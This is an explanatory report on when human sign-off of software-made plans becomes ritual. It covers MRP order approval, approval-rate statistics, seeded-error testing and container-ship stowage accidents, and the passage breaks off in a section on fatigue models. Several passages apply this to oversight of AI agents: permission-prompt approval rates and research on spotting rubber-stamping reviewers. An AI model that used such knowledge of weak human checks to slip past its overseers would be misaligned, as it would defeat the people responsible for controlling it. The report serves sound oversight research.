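# When human sign-off on planning and scheduling software becomes ritual

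## What it means to sign off a computer-made plan, and how to tell when the check is empty

Planning and scheduling software works out what an organization should do, when, and with which people and materials. Factories use it to decide what to make and buy, shops to restock shelves, shipping lines to place containers on a ship, and airlines and hospitals to roster staff. The software produces a *proposal*, such as a plan, schedule, roster or order. Usually a named person must accept the proposal before anyone carries it out, which is called *sign-off*, or approval. If the approver changes or refuses the proposal, that is an *override*.

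The arrangement is decades old. Joseph Orlicky developed the factory version, material requirements planning (MRP), in 1964, and about 8,000 companies had it by 1981. Developers have since built the same arrangement into AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. An *approval gate* is a point where an agent or system must stop until a person approves. A *permission prompt* is an approval gate for a single action, such as running a command.

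### How the software arrives at a proposal

MRP is the part of business software that works out what to make or buy, and when. For example, a factory builds 40 garden pumps a week, each with one motor from a supplier, and has 100 motors in stock. The supplier ships motors in boxes of 100, and the lead time on record (the wait between order and delivery) is two weeks. The software subtracts each week's need from the stock until the figure drops below zero, which happens in week 3, when the factory would be 20 motors short. It then counts back two weeks from the start of week 3 and proposes ordering one box today.

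| Week | Motors needed | Stock at week's end, no order | Stock at week's end, with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | −20 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | −60 | 40 |

The constraints here are the box size and the rule that stock may not fall below zero. Plain MRP has hardly any objective beyond covering the need without buying too early. Software for rosters or cargo has to choose among many feasible plans, so its designers usually give it an explicit objective, such as lowest cost, and the software searches for the plan that scores best.

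The software issues warnings along with the orders. Suppose the factory already had a box of motors on order for week 5. Under the logic in SAP's *Rescheduling Check*, the planner would see the message "Bring process forward", and the software would propose a further order only if that box did not cover the need. If a customer cancels, the planner may get a cancel message with the surplus quantity. A company can also let the software process these messages by itself, according to Infor's *Order and order planning exception messages*. Oracle's *Reviewing Planning Exceptions* also includes warnings about overdue orders and overloaded resources. Real factories plan many parts, and Nethi's *Manage Material Requirements Planning Exception Messages in SAP* puts the number of messages at hundreds or thousands, depending on the size of the business.

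The arithmetic for the motors is right, but the proposal can still be bad. Suppose the supplier has moved its warehouse and now needs three weeks to deliver instead of two. The motors arrive at the start of week 4, and the factory builds 20 too few pumps in week 3. A planner who has heard about the move will look for 20 motors elsewhere, but one who only compares the order with the purchasing screen will see the old two-week delivery time, because both screens use the same record. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which two checks miss the same error because they share data, software or assumptions. A wrong stock count can do more damage. If the record lists 1,000 motors instead of 100, the software proposes no motor orders for about five months, so a planner who approves orders one by one has no order to check.

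### What the approver actually does

Approving a plan can take very little effort. Microsoft's manual for planned orders describes approval as optional, and a planner can select any number of orders and press "Approve" once for all of them. Setting an edited order to "Approved" also has a purely technical use, because it stops the next planning run from overwriting the planner's edits. Purchase orders have an approval workflow, but according to a Microsoft support note, planned orders have no separate one.

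"Firming" turns a planned order into a real one. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* describes a "Firm all" button that firms every order on the page, regardless of which boxes the planner has ticked, and two ways to firm orders automatically, by date or by a stored query, without anyone acting on individual orders. The manual warns that "uncritical firming" can create unwanted orders in massive numbers and tells users to preview the list. Infor's software records approval more plainly. Its *Order statuses in Enterprise Planning* defines "Confirmed" as meaning that the planner has approved the order and that it is ready for execution, but the status itself shows only that somebody set it.

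### What sign-off is for, and what can outlive it

Organizations want a person to sign off partly to catch errors, such as a stock count with an extra zero, and partly to add knowledge the software lacks, such as the news about the warehouse. They also want a named person to be responsible for the order if the motors fail to arrive.

A planner can become responsible for a plan just by signing it. One who ticks 400 orders and presses "Approve" without opening any of them has caught no errors and added no knowledge, but the log still names that planner as the approver of every order. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same weakness in process plants, where managers made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention to automatic equipment: "Unfortunately people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*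 (2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements that still look like human control while people's actual control weakens. Such arrangements can last a long time, because the signature still establishes who accepted the plan and the loss of control only becomes apparent when a bad plan gets through.

*Ritual approval* is sign-off that people still give and record but that no longer affects whether a bad proposal goes through. Often the check once worked but has decayed, as when a planner who used to ring the supplier no longer does. Two terms from psychology describe this decay. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its known error rate warrants, and *automation bias* is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency appears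 when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency* notes, citing earlier studies, that even expert operators who know a machine's limits may adopt its proposals without question.

In other cases the check was never workable, and the approval was a ritual from the first day. Bainbridge explained why this can happen. A computer can consider more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for that judgment either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The scheduling study suggests a partial remedy, which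 is to lay out results the way schedulers expect. Schedulers needed this to perform well and avoid complacency, whereas understanding the algorithm took so much effort that their performance suffered.

A healthy check can look the same as a decayed or unworkable one. If the supplier data are clean and the software is good, a planner may read every line and still object only once in 500 orders. Telling the three apart matters because they need different remedies. A decayed check needs its time and attention restored, an unworkable one needs a different design, and a healthy one needs no change.

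### Why the approval rate cannot settle the matter

Many systems record how often people approve proposals, so managers and critics look at the approval rate first. It depends on three quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all proposals that are bad. The *detection rate* is the share of bad proposals that the approver stops. The *false rejection rate* is the share of good proposals that the approver refuses.

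Approval rate = 1 − (base rate × detection rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false rejection rate)

Suppose 2% of plans are bad. A reviewer who catches 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones approves about 97% of all plans (1 − 0.018 − 0.0098). A reviewer who catches only 10% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 2.6% of the good ones also approves about 97% (1 − 0.002 − 0.0255). The table compares these two reviewers over 1,000 plans, in round numbers, and adds one who rejects 2.8% of plans at random and one who works with much better software.

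| Reviewer | Bad plans | Bad plans stopped | Good plans refused | Plans approved | Bad plans let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | 20 | 18 | 10 | 972 | 2 |
| Catches 10% | 20 | 2 | 25 | 973 | 18 |
| Refuses at random | 20 | 1 | 27 | 972 | 19 |
| Catches 90%, better software | 2 | 2 | 26 | 972 | 0 |

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, a framework from psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. The usual measure of how well they tell things apart, d′, compares the detection rate with the false rejection rate and is zero for someone who rejects at random. It is about 3.6 for the reviewer who catches 90% and about 0.7 for the one who catches 10%.

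The approval rate limits the share of bad plans that reviewers can be catching. Every bad plan they stop is a refusal, so that share cannot exceed the refusal rate divided by the proportion of plans that are bad. If people refuse 3% of proposals and 10% are bad, they are catching at most 30% of the bad ones. If only 2% are bad, they could be catching all of them or none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. But this test requires a measured error rate, which few organizations will have unless somebody has independently checked a sample of proposals.

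Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, from which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) infers that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the percentage alone cannot establish it. Approval counts can also include overrides when planners must press "Approve" to protect their own edits, as in Microsoft's software.

### Evidence that can separate a working check from an empty one

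The most direct evidence comes from *seeded errors*, known faults that someone places in proposals to measure how many the reviewer catches. Airports have done this for years with fake weapons in X-ray images of baggage. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system put a fake threat into 2.9% of bags and told screeners at once whether the item they had reported was a fake. Screeners who caught more fakes also tended to catch more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the fakes, and earlier research had found that about a third of the fakes looked unrealistic. A detection rate from seeded errors is therefore more likely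 to be too high than too low.

It also takes many trials to score an individual. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, when nearly everyone scored high, reaching the same reliability took 189 fakes. A planner who met one seeded order a week would need almost two years to reach 100. A company could learn about its planners as a group much sooner. If ten planners together caught 80 out of 100 seeded orders, the company would know the group's detection rate to within about eight percentage points. It still wouldn't know the false rejection rate. The airport study couldn't measure that either, because the system there counted false alarms together with bags refused over liquids and laptops. To measure it, testers would also have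 to plant proposals they know to be good.

On Bainbridge's account, it is a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, as these tests do, because operators then stop trusting the system. The airport dealt with this by telling screeners straight away which threats were fake. A factory would have to do the same and also pull each seeded order before it reached a supplier. Even so, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option in *Human review*. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose using the share of seeded flawed proposals that people override to measure whether staff at AI companies judge AI agents' proposals for themselves or rubber-stamp them. They too expect such tests to overstate how well reviewers do, because people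 behave differently when they suspect a test.

Seeded errors can also help show whether a check has decayed or could never have worked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends periodically measuring what reviewers catch unaided, as well as their catch rate over time. If planners find the fault when they have an hour and a telephone but miss it during normal work, the check is possible but working conditions are undermining it. More time will not help if they miss the fault even with the hour.

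Review time is easier to collect, but it is weaker evidence of a real check. Four hundred approvals in two minutes average 0.3 seconds each, so nobody read the orders unless the planner had already studied them on another screen. Slow approval proves much less about whether anyone checked the plan, and so does an approver's confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new interface for checking an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

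The reasons people give for rejections are more telling. Of the two reviewers with a 2% base rate and a 97% approval rate, the one who catches most bad plans is right in 18 of 28 refusals and the other in 2 of 27, a difference that anyone who reads those refusals will see. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects an error and names the criterion it violated, because a generally suspicious overseer will hit some errors by accident. Human planners can be suspicious in the same way. *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (Fransoo and Wiers, 2008) found that planners largely disregarded the software's proposals even though its model represented the factory adequately, so a high override rate doesn't prove that planners are detecting errors either. The ICO asks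 organizations to log overrides together with the reasons. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO's earlier test for an empty review had two parts: reviewers routinely agree with the system, and they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Because a good reviewer and a poor one can have the same approval rate, the test has to rely mostly on the second part.

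Last, an organization can take plans that turned out to be bad and trace who approved them, what that person could see, and whether a refusal would have changed anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends this kind of analysis, along with reports of near misses. Such analysis is the richest evidence on how a check fails, and much of what is known about sign-off comes from accident investigations of this type. But these investigations overrepresent failed checks, because an investigator who works back from a lost cargo starts with a bad plan that somebody approved and seldom hears about the bad plans that the same officers sent back.

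## Container ships: officers approving stowage plans made ashore

A stowage plan assigns every container on a ship to a slot. Planners ashore draw it up with software, and the ship's officers approve it, usually when the ship is already at the berth and the cranes are about to start. When containers go overboard or crush one another, government investigators sometimes determine who approved the plan and what that person had checked.

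Such losses are rare. Shipping lines lost 576 containers in 2024 out of about 250 million carried, and their ten-year average is 1,274 a year, according to The Nautical Institute's *Carriage of Cargoes and Containers at the IMO* (2025). These figures are weak evidence of how often plans are bad, because nobody investigates a badly planned stack that crosses the sea without trouble.

### From the planning office to the master

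Four people handle the plan before the ship sails. The shore planner, who works for the company that operates or charters the ship and may be in another country, turns a list of booked containers into a draft plan. *Teamwork makes the dream work* (2020), by the marine insurer North Club, lists what this planner should take into account, including the rules for dangerous goods, the ship's stability on departure, the weight of each stack and the forces on the lashings that hold the containers down.

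The terminal planner, who works for the port, replaces forecast weights with verified ones, takes out containers that have not arrived, and decides the order in which the cranes will work. The chief officer, who runs cargo operations on board, then checks the result on the ship's loading computer and approves it. The master has ultimate responsibility for the safety of the ship. But *Estimate of containers lost at sea* (2025), from the World Shipping Council, the shipping lines' trade body, also assigns duties to the vessel operator, which must arrange a safe stowage, and to the terminal, which must stow each container properly.

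They all have to follow the ship's cargo securing manual, which sets out how to stack and lash containers on that ship. SOLAS, the international safety convention for ships, makes this compulsory. A classification society, a private body that certifies ships to technical standards, normally approves the manual.

Some of the manual's limits are easy to check by hand, such as the maximum weight of a stack, which only requires adding up the container weights. The forces on a stack are harder to check. When a ship rolls, the stack pushes the lowest containers sideways, pulls upward on the fittings on one side and presses down on the corner posts on the other. These forces increase when heavy containers are near the top. They also increase with metacentric height (GM), a measure of how strongly the ship rights itself, because a ship with a large GM swings back faster. A lashing-force check calculates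 the forces for the worst motion the designers expect at sea and compares them with the limits. Nobody does this by hand for a whole ship in port, so the approval depends on what the software can calculate and on whether someone runs the calculation.

### Annabella: two programs with the same error

On 26 February 2007, while the container ship Annabella was in the Baltic, its chief officer found on his morning rounds that a stack of seven 30-foot containers had collapsed in a hold. The weight had crushed the bottom two. The top three were tanks full of butylene, a flammable gas. They did not leak, but Helsinki refused to let the ship in, and the port of Kotka set up a 400-metre restricted area around the ship.

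Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) traced the plan to Aarhus, Denmark, where the charterer, Unifeeder, employed five planners, one of them part-time, for 41 ships. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collapse of cargo containers on Annabella* (2007), three of them had been ships' officers and the other two had 15 and 25 years' planning experience. The planners relied on the ships' crews to find mistakes, and expected each chief officer to examine every aspect of a plan critically before loading began.

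The stack weighed 225 tonnes, although the limit for 30-foot containers in that hold was 150 tonnes. The planners' program could not handle 30-foot containers and changed them to 40-foot ones without displaying a message. The limit for 40-foot containers was 240 tonnes, so the alarm did not go off. A later test with more than 240 tonnes confirmed that the alarm itself worked.

The ship used a different program from a different company, and it made the same conversion. This common-mode failure is hard to notice because a chief officer would take the lack of an alarm from a separately written program as confirmation. MAIB did not establish why both programs had the same gap. Unifeeder's supplier had worked from the shipbuilder's data, so a common source is possible.

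Outside review might not have found the error. No rule required anyone to approve the planners' program. The classification society approved the ship's program in March 2007, after the accident, but its approval covered hull strength and stability, not the parts of the program that dealt with containers and lashings. MAIB found this was normal across the industry.

The chief officer received the plan by email at noon on 22 February, almost six hours before the ship reached the Rotterdam berth where it loaded the stack. He checked it by putting the file into the ship's computer, confirming that the loads on the hull were acceptable and looking at the positions of dangerous and refrigerated cargo. Whether he could also have caught the overweight stack depends on which limit is meant.

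| Limit | Allowed | Actual | What the chief officer had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 30-foot stack in this hold | 150 tonnes | 225 tonnes | A plan on the cargo office wall gave the figure, but the computer applied 240 |
| The same limit at the ship's real GM | 90 tonnes, with lashing bars | 225 tonnes | The manual advised reducing weights, but he had no reduced figure |
| Weight on top of the lowest container | 100.5 tonnes | 191 tonnes | Only a plate on the container itself |

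The chief officer could have found the breach of the 150-tonne limit by adding seven weights and comparing the total with the limit posted on the wall, and that would have been enough to stop the plan. The shipbuilder worked out the 90-tonne limit only after the accident. The posted limits assumed a GM of no more than 0.8 metres, but Annabella exceeded that on all eleven departures that MAIB lists for January to May 2007, partly because it carried extra ballast water for sailing in ice. MAIB concluded that the chief officer could not have known the strength of the individual containers from the information he had when he checked the plan.

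The chief officer had also been in the job for only two months, after ten days of learning the duties while still working as second officer. His predecessor had shown him the loading computer but not the special rules for 30-foot containers, which required lashing bars in that hold. Those rules were on a drawing that the manual's introduction did not list. No 30-foot container on the ship had ever had lashing bars, and this stack had none. The day before the plan arrived, an inspector had found that several of the crew, including the chief officer, were not getting their legal minimum of rest.

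Officers' approval had sometimes worked on sister ships. Unifeeder's planners had proposed overweight stacks of 30-foot containers for those ships before, and in some cases the crew noticed before loading and agreed a new plan with the planners. But Unifeeder had no procedure for learning from these cases. It corrected each plan without fixing the program, which produced bad plans just as often and left the next chief officer to catch the same error. MAIB thought that a review of the earlier cases would probably have exposed the faulty software and prevented the collapse.

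On other occasions nobody noticed the overweight stacks and they arrived safely, even on the accident voyage. In Antwerp, the port after Rotterdam, the ship took on two more stacks of 30-foot containers, one on each side of the stack that later collapsed. They weighed 152 and 179 tonnes and had no lashing bars either. Both stayed up in the same heavy seas, with only minor damage from the collapse between them. Planners who judged their work by what arrived intact would have concluded that stacks like these were safe.

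The terminal also departed slightly from the plan the chief officer had approved. One of the seven containers was missing, so the terminal replaced it with a similar one, and MAIB found no sign that anyone told the chief officer before he received the final plan at the end of loading. The replacement was about 400 kilograms lighter and made no difference here, but terminals across the industry routinely made such exchanges.

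MAIB doubted that a chief officer in this position would have enough influence to slow loading for a detailed check. It recommended that the International Chamber of Shipping, a trade association of shipowners, develop a code of practice with the industry. Under the code, officers would get enough time to verify plans, and planners would have seagoing experience or training in ship safety. Loading programs would cover the whole securing manual and be properly approved, and companies would formally review planning errors. MAIB separately told Unifeeder to set up such reviews.

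Both companies corrected their programs. Unifeeder also limited stacks of 30-foot containers to three high on all its chartered ships. Three of the heavy containers from the accident would weigh about 96 tonnes, far below 150 tonnes but slightly above the 90-tonne limit that applied on that voyage. The rule is crude, but anyone can see whether a stack breaks it, and it does not depend on the software recognizing the container.

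### YM Efficiency: a completed checklist and a missing calculation

Shortly after midnight on 1 June 2018, the YM Efficiency rolled heavily off New South Wales on its way from Kaohsiung, Taiwan, to Sydney. It lost 81 containers overboard, and another 62 were damaged. The plan for the stacks that fell dated from a port call of about nine hours on 13 May, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed in *Loss of containers overboard from YM Efficiency* (2020).

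| Time on 13 May 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| About two hours before arrival | The proposed plan reaches the ship by email |
| 12:00 to 14:00 | The chief officer rests |
| About 14:00 | The harbour pilot boards |
| 14:48 | The ship berths |
| About 15:15 | The terminal planner delivers the plan file |
| About 15:45 | The ship receives the final, verified plan |
| 16:00 | Loading and unloading begin |
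| Shortly before midnight | The ship sails, having loaded 881 containers and unloaded two |

The chief officer received the terminal's file 45 minutes before work started and had 15 minutes with the final version. He could hardly have used the emailed copy, because it arrived around the time of his rest and the pilot boarded straight afterwards. Forty-five minutes for 881 containers is about three seconds each, too little to read the plan line by line. With the loading computer, he might have had time to find that something was wrong, but probably not to fix it.

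He approved the plan without asking for changes and completed the company's checklist, in which the checks he had made looked the same as one he had not. Some entries described real checks, such as comparing each stack's weight with the strength of the deck, and the ATSB later confirmed that no stack exceeded that limit. But another entry read "vertical weight distribution in compliance with lashing system recommendation", and he told investigators that he had not run the lashing-force check, which would have exposed the problem. He also recorded that the dangerous goods complied with the rules, but the ship's computer later found ten unresolved conflicts in which dangerous goods were too close to refrigerated containers or to incompatible dangerous goods.

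The difference between the two weight limits may have made the omission harder to notice. The deck could support a 110-tonne stack of 40-foot containers. The securing manual's limits for the same stacks could be much lower, because they also accounted for the forces on containers and lashings. So a stack could pass the deck-strength check and still break its fittings in a heavy roll.

After the accident, the ship's manager, Yang Ming, ran the lashing-force check on the plan with the same program the ship carried, which displays forces over the limit in red. In the two bays that lost containers, the calculated lifting force exceeded the limit in 18 places. The highest was 655 kilonewtons, 262% of the 250 the manual allowed. The twistlocks, which lock one container to the next, had a minimum breaking strength of 500 kilonewtons. Loads on the corner posts reached 152% of the manual's limit.

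Parts of the problem were visible without calculation. The planners had stacked tall "high-cube" containers eight high where the manual's layout stopped at seven, and had put many heavy containers above lighter ones. The manual allowed departures from its layouts only if a calculation showed that the forces stayed within the limits.

The chief officer and the master said they did not know how to set up and use the lashing-force check. The ATSB found no evidence that the company had trained them on the program before the accident. Junior officers usually learned it from senior ones on the job, and masters supervised newly promoted chief officers until they were confident. This chief officer had held the rank for many years, so nobody supervised his checks.

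The master's approval added no further check. He considered the chief officer capable and expected him to raise any difficulties with the plan. When the chief officer raised none, the master assumed that he had approved the plan and that no significant problem remained. But an officer who has not run a check has no difficulties to raise, so the master could not tell from the silence whether the plan was sound.

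If the chief officer had run the calculation at 15:20 and seen the red figures, one of the two bays would have been easier to fix than the other. It was still empty, and the ATSB thought loading the heavier containers there first would have been fairly simple. The other bay already held five layers from Shanghai. Almost all the containers planned for the top were heavier than those directly beneath, so the terminal would have had to find other places for them or lift the Shanghai containers off and put them back on top. The loading program could not suggest a solution, so officers had to move containers around by trial and error, and each move could create a new conflict somewhere else. Under the company's procedures, officers were supposed to ask the shore for help, but the shore planners had no software that could calculate lashing forces.

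Every extra crane movement would have cost money, and a delay would have affected other ships' berths. The ATSB concluded, as MAIB had after Annabella, that a chief officer would be unlikely to have the influence to hold up loading. This was a judgment, because nobody on the YM Efficiency found the fault and tried to refuse the plan. Officers on Annabella's sister ships could sometimes get plans amended, but those amendments corrected overweight stacks of 30-foot containers found before loading, while the YM Efficiency's plan needed changes to two whole bays.

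It is also uncertain how much the bad plan contributed to the loss. The ATSB never found out why the ship rolled. The ship heeled nearly 30 degrees, but the lashing calculations assumed a maximum of 25.1, so even a plan within the limits might have failed. Still, the other bays went through the same roll with almost no damage, and their calculated forces were within the limits except at a few places in one bay. This supports the ATSB's view that the stowage contributed, although the forces also depend on a bay's position on the ship.

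There had been a warning on the YM Efficiency too. After containers on the ship were damaged in January 2018, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority inspected it and found irregularities in the weights and distribution of containers, mostly in the forward bays where the damage had occurred. Four months later the ship sailed with similar faults further aft.

### Moving the lashing check ashore

The plan passed through three workplaces before the ship sailed, and nobody tested it against the limits it broke. The software at Yang Ming's planning centre in Keelung did not check lashing forces, and neither did the terminal's. According to Yang Ming, someone checked the plan against the deck-strength limit, which it met, before it went to the ship. The chief officer repeated this check on board.

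Most of Yang Ming's planners were former seafarers or graduates of maritime colleges, the kind of background MAIB had wanted for planners after Annabella, but that experience or training did not help them find forces their software could not calculate.

Yang Ming told investigators that it was impossible to run the check ashore, because planners did not have the final weights and could not know which containers would arrive late or not at all. A check on forecast weights cannot establish that the final plan is safe, but it can catch a plan that is badly wrong, and the ship can repeat the calculation when the final weights are in. The ATSB asked other large operators and found that several already considered lashing forces from the start of planning, which made an unsafe plan less likely to reach the ship.

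By December 2018 Yang Ming had changed its procedures to require a lashing-force check both at the planning centre and on board. It also introduced regular training for shore planners, an examination for trainees and periodic training for ships' officers. The YM Efficiency and its sister ships received new lashing software approved by a classification society, and the planning centre was to use it too. The ATSB issued no formal recommendation. In its record of the safety issue, it accepted the shore check as a practical way to reduce the risk of unsafe plans reaching ships late. Its chief commissioner, Greg Hood, said in the ATSB's *Loss of containers overboard highlights the importance of effective container stowage planning* (2020) that planning ashore offers the best opportunity to make a plan safe.

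The main advantage is that plans are easier to correct ashore. A shore planner who sees a red figure can move containers on a screen, before the terminal has arranged its cranes and sometimes before the containers underneath are on board. Officers should therefore receive a smaller share of bad plans. They still need the training on board, because the change does not by itself make them better at spotting the bad plans that remain. Using the same software in both places also means that an error in it will reach both. On Annabella, even two separately written programs had not prevented an error from reaching both ship and shore.

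The Ever Smart lost 42 containers in October 2017 even though its chief officer and the shore planners used the same version of a loading program that could calculate lashing forces. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the loss of 42 containers* (2020), the program warned that three forces could exceed their limits in each of the two outer stacks of the bay that later collapsed, with one force at 250% of its limit. The chief officer found no problem with the plan for that bay, the master raised no concerns, and the ship sailed. MAIB concluded that the officers had either ignored the warnings or failed to acknowledge them.

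The display may have made that easier, because a figure over the limit turned grey, whereas the YM Efficiency's program showed it in red. MAIB did not say whether the colour affected anyone's decision. The master had commanded ships for ten years and had been through a similar loss of containers four years before, so inexperience was not an obvious explanation.

On the Ever Smart, as on the YM Efficiency, planners ashore broke the limits in the securing manual and the officers on board let the plan through. But the Ever Smart's officers, unlike the YM Efficiency's, had the result of the calculation, so training people to run the check would not have been enough. The plan was only one of several likely causes. The outer stacks lacked the extra lashings that the manual required, and other lashings on the ship were loose. The ship had rolled no more than 12 degrees, but its bow had been slamming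 into the waves hard enough to shake the stern.

MAIB wrote that plans this far outside the limits were not uncommon, and that the commercial consequences made it impractical to expect officers to correct them on such a scale. It placed the responsibility on shore planners and recommended that the company, Evergreen, train them to use the loading program and understand why the limits matter. In an earlier case, the P&O Nedlloyd Genoa lost 27 containers in 2006 after the shipping company's planners, the terminal and the chief officer had all missed errors in the plan.

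### Rules and practice up to 2026

Regulators have been slow to deal with the software. On the Annabella, the Ever Smart and the YM Efficiency, the classification society's approval of the loading computer covered the ship's strength and stability but not the lashing calculations. After the CMA CGM G. Washington lost 137 containers in 2018, MAIB asked the classification society Bureau Veritas to review its rules and approval procedure, and to require lashing software to show the largest roll and pitch angles for the ship's condition. MAIB's report, *Loss of cargo containers overboard from container ship CMA CGM G. Washington*, also recommended updating the cargo plan wherever terminals weigh containers before loading.

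A common international standard has taken longer. The classification societies' association, IACS, first asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to endorse an interpretation that would let lashing software supplement the securing manual. An IMO sub-committee decided that this went beyond an interpretation. Germany and IACS's *Proposed revision of MSC.1/Circ.1353/Rev.2* (2024) instead proposed performance standards, so that societies would approve such software consistently. The sub-committee continued the work in September 2025, with a final draft due at its September 2026 session, according to DNV's *IMO CCC 11*. It still had to decide how to standardize the calculations and what tests the software must pass.

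The IMO sub-committee chose not to make lashing software compulsory. Kühl (2025), writing for the marine insurers' association IUMI in *IMO Sub-Committee (CCC 12)*, called this regrettable. The alternative to the software is to follow the manual's fixed layouts, but the ATSB had described efficient planning without a loading computer as highly impractical, if not impossible, on modern ships. The sub-committee also listed possible measures against container losses, including the "validation" of stowage plans, but closed that line of work. Governments and observer organizations that want new rules on these points will have to submit new proposals.

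New SOLAS provisions on lost containers came into force on 1 January 2026. They are in the convention's chapter on safety of navigation (Lloyd's Register, *CCC 10 Summary Report*, 2024), not the chapter that contains the requirements for stowing and securing cargo.

Better evidence on ordinary voyages may come from port inspections. From 1 September to 30 November 2026, port authorities in the Paris and Tokyo agreements on ship inspection ran a joint campaign on cargo securing. Inspectors used a common questionnaire and could detain a ship over serious faults, according to Paris MoU's *Paris and Tokyo MoUs launch 2026 Concentrated Inspection Campaign on Cargo Securing*. In *The 2026 PSC CIC on cargo securing*, the classification society DNV told shipowners beforehand to expect questions about whether crews understood and followed the manual, including its stack limits. Unlike accident investigators,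 these inspectors also see ships that have lost no cargo, so their results could give a first idea of how often loaded ships break the limits. The results will be less useful for estimating how many bad plans officers stopped, because a corrected plan leaves no fault on deck for inspectors to find.

Meanwhile the limits are becoming harder to check by eye. In June 2026 the classification society ABS launched an online tool that adjusts the lashing calculation to the route, the season and, on short voyages, the weather forecast. According to MarineLink's *ABS Launches Eagle CRoute Containership Solution* (2026), ABS presented the tool as a response to growing pressure for faster loading decisions. Limits that reflect the actual voyage may well be more accurate than a fixed table, but the officer can no longer compare a stack with a number on the wall, as Annabella's chief officer could have,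 and has to rely on the software for the limit as well as the forces.

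## Crew rosters approved on a fatigue score, and rest-hour records made to pass

Someone who approves a crew roster has to judge how tired people will be on a shift they have not worked yet, but the roster lists only hours. Many transport companies therefore use a *biomathematical fatigue model*, a program that turns hours of duty into a fatigue score, which the approver compares with a limit. Ships use a simpler program that compares the rest hours seafarers record with the legal minimum.

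Approval can become a ritual with either program. A fatigue score calculated from correct hours can be low even when the crew is tired. At sea, the program's calculations are often correct but use hours that somebody has altered.

### How a model turns hours into a score

FAID (Fatigue Audit InterDyne) was the most common fatigue model on Australian railways when the Independent Transport Safety Regulator (ITSR) of New South Wales reviewed it. According to ITSR's *Use of bio-mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010), an alert to rail companies, FAID calculates its score from hours worked. Each hour adds points, most in the early morning and fewest in the late afternoon and early evening, and those points fall at a constant rate to zero over seven days. Time off lowers the score as quickly at noon, when many people cannot sleep easily, as it does at midnight.

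The score leaves out how long a person has been awake and whether they slept. It also leaves out the difficulty of the work, grogginess right after waking, age, health, caffeine and where the person sleeps. Every hour off duty counts as a chance to recover, so an hour's drive home apparently lowers the score as much as an hour in bed. The model also relies on group averages, so ITSR warned companies not to use it to decide whether a particular person was fit for work.

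A simplified version of the formula, with invented points, shows what follows from this. A night shift from 22:00 to 06:00 adds 16 points, which lose a seventh of their original value each day. A train driver comes back from a week off and works one night shift after another. On the first day the driver gets up at 07:00 as usual and cannot sleep in the afternoon. After each shift the driver sleeps from 08:00 to 13:00.

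| Night | Points from this shift | Points left from earlier nights | Score | Hours awake when the shift ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 23 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 17 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 | 41 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 | 41 | 57 | 17 |
| 7 | 16 | 48 | 64 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 48 | 64 | 17 |

The score is lowest at the end of the first night, when the driver has been awake for 23 hours, so that night is the least likely to exceed whatever limit the company chooses. The later increase is reasonable, because a driver who sleeps five hours a day becomes more tired as the week goes on. But from the seventh night the score stops rising, even though the driver continues to lose sleep, because each new shift only offsets the shrinking contribution of older ones.

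ITSR described both effects in FAID. A first night shift often scores in the low range if it follows more than two days off, although people often report being very tired on that shift.

### How 80 points became a pass mark

FAID's developers told users to set their own limits by assessing the risks of the work. But they had also written in reports and articles that scores below 80 were generally consistent with a safe system of work and scores above 100 with an unsafe one. Whether a score between 80 and 100 was safe depended on the context. ITSR found that many rail companies simply applied these general statements.

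The figure of 80 came from research that compared the effects of staying awake for a long time with those of drinking. People who had been awake for 21 to 22 hours since 8 a.m. performed about as badly as people with more than 0.05% alcohol in their blood, and the researchers matched this to a score of 80. ITSR thought the evidence linking such figures to safety at work was not strong. Shift workers tend to lose some sleep on many days in a row, which affects them differently from one very long day. The limit doesn't reliably catch a very long day either. The driver in the example goes past 22 hours awake on the first night, but most of those hours count as rest.

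ITSR also calculated the effect of working the same shift every day indefinitely. The sleep estimates in the table also come from FAID, which produces them as a separate output based on data from train drivers.

| Shift, repeated every day | Highest score FAID ever reaches | Estimated sleep in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30 to 05:30 | 100 | 4.3 hours |
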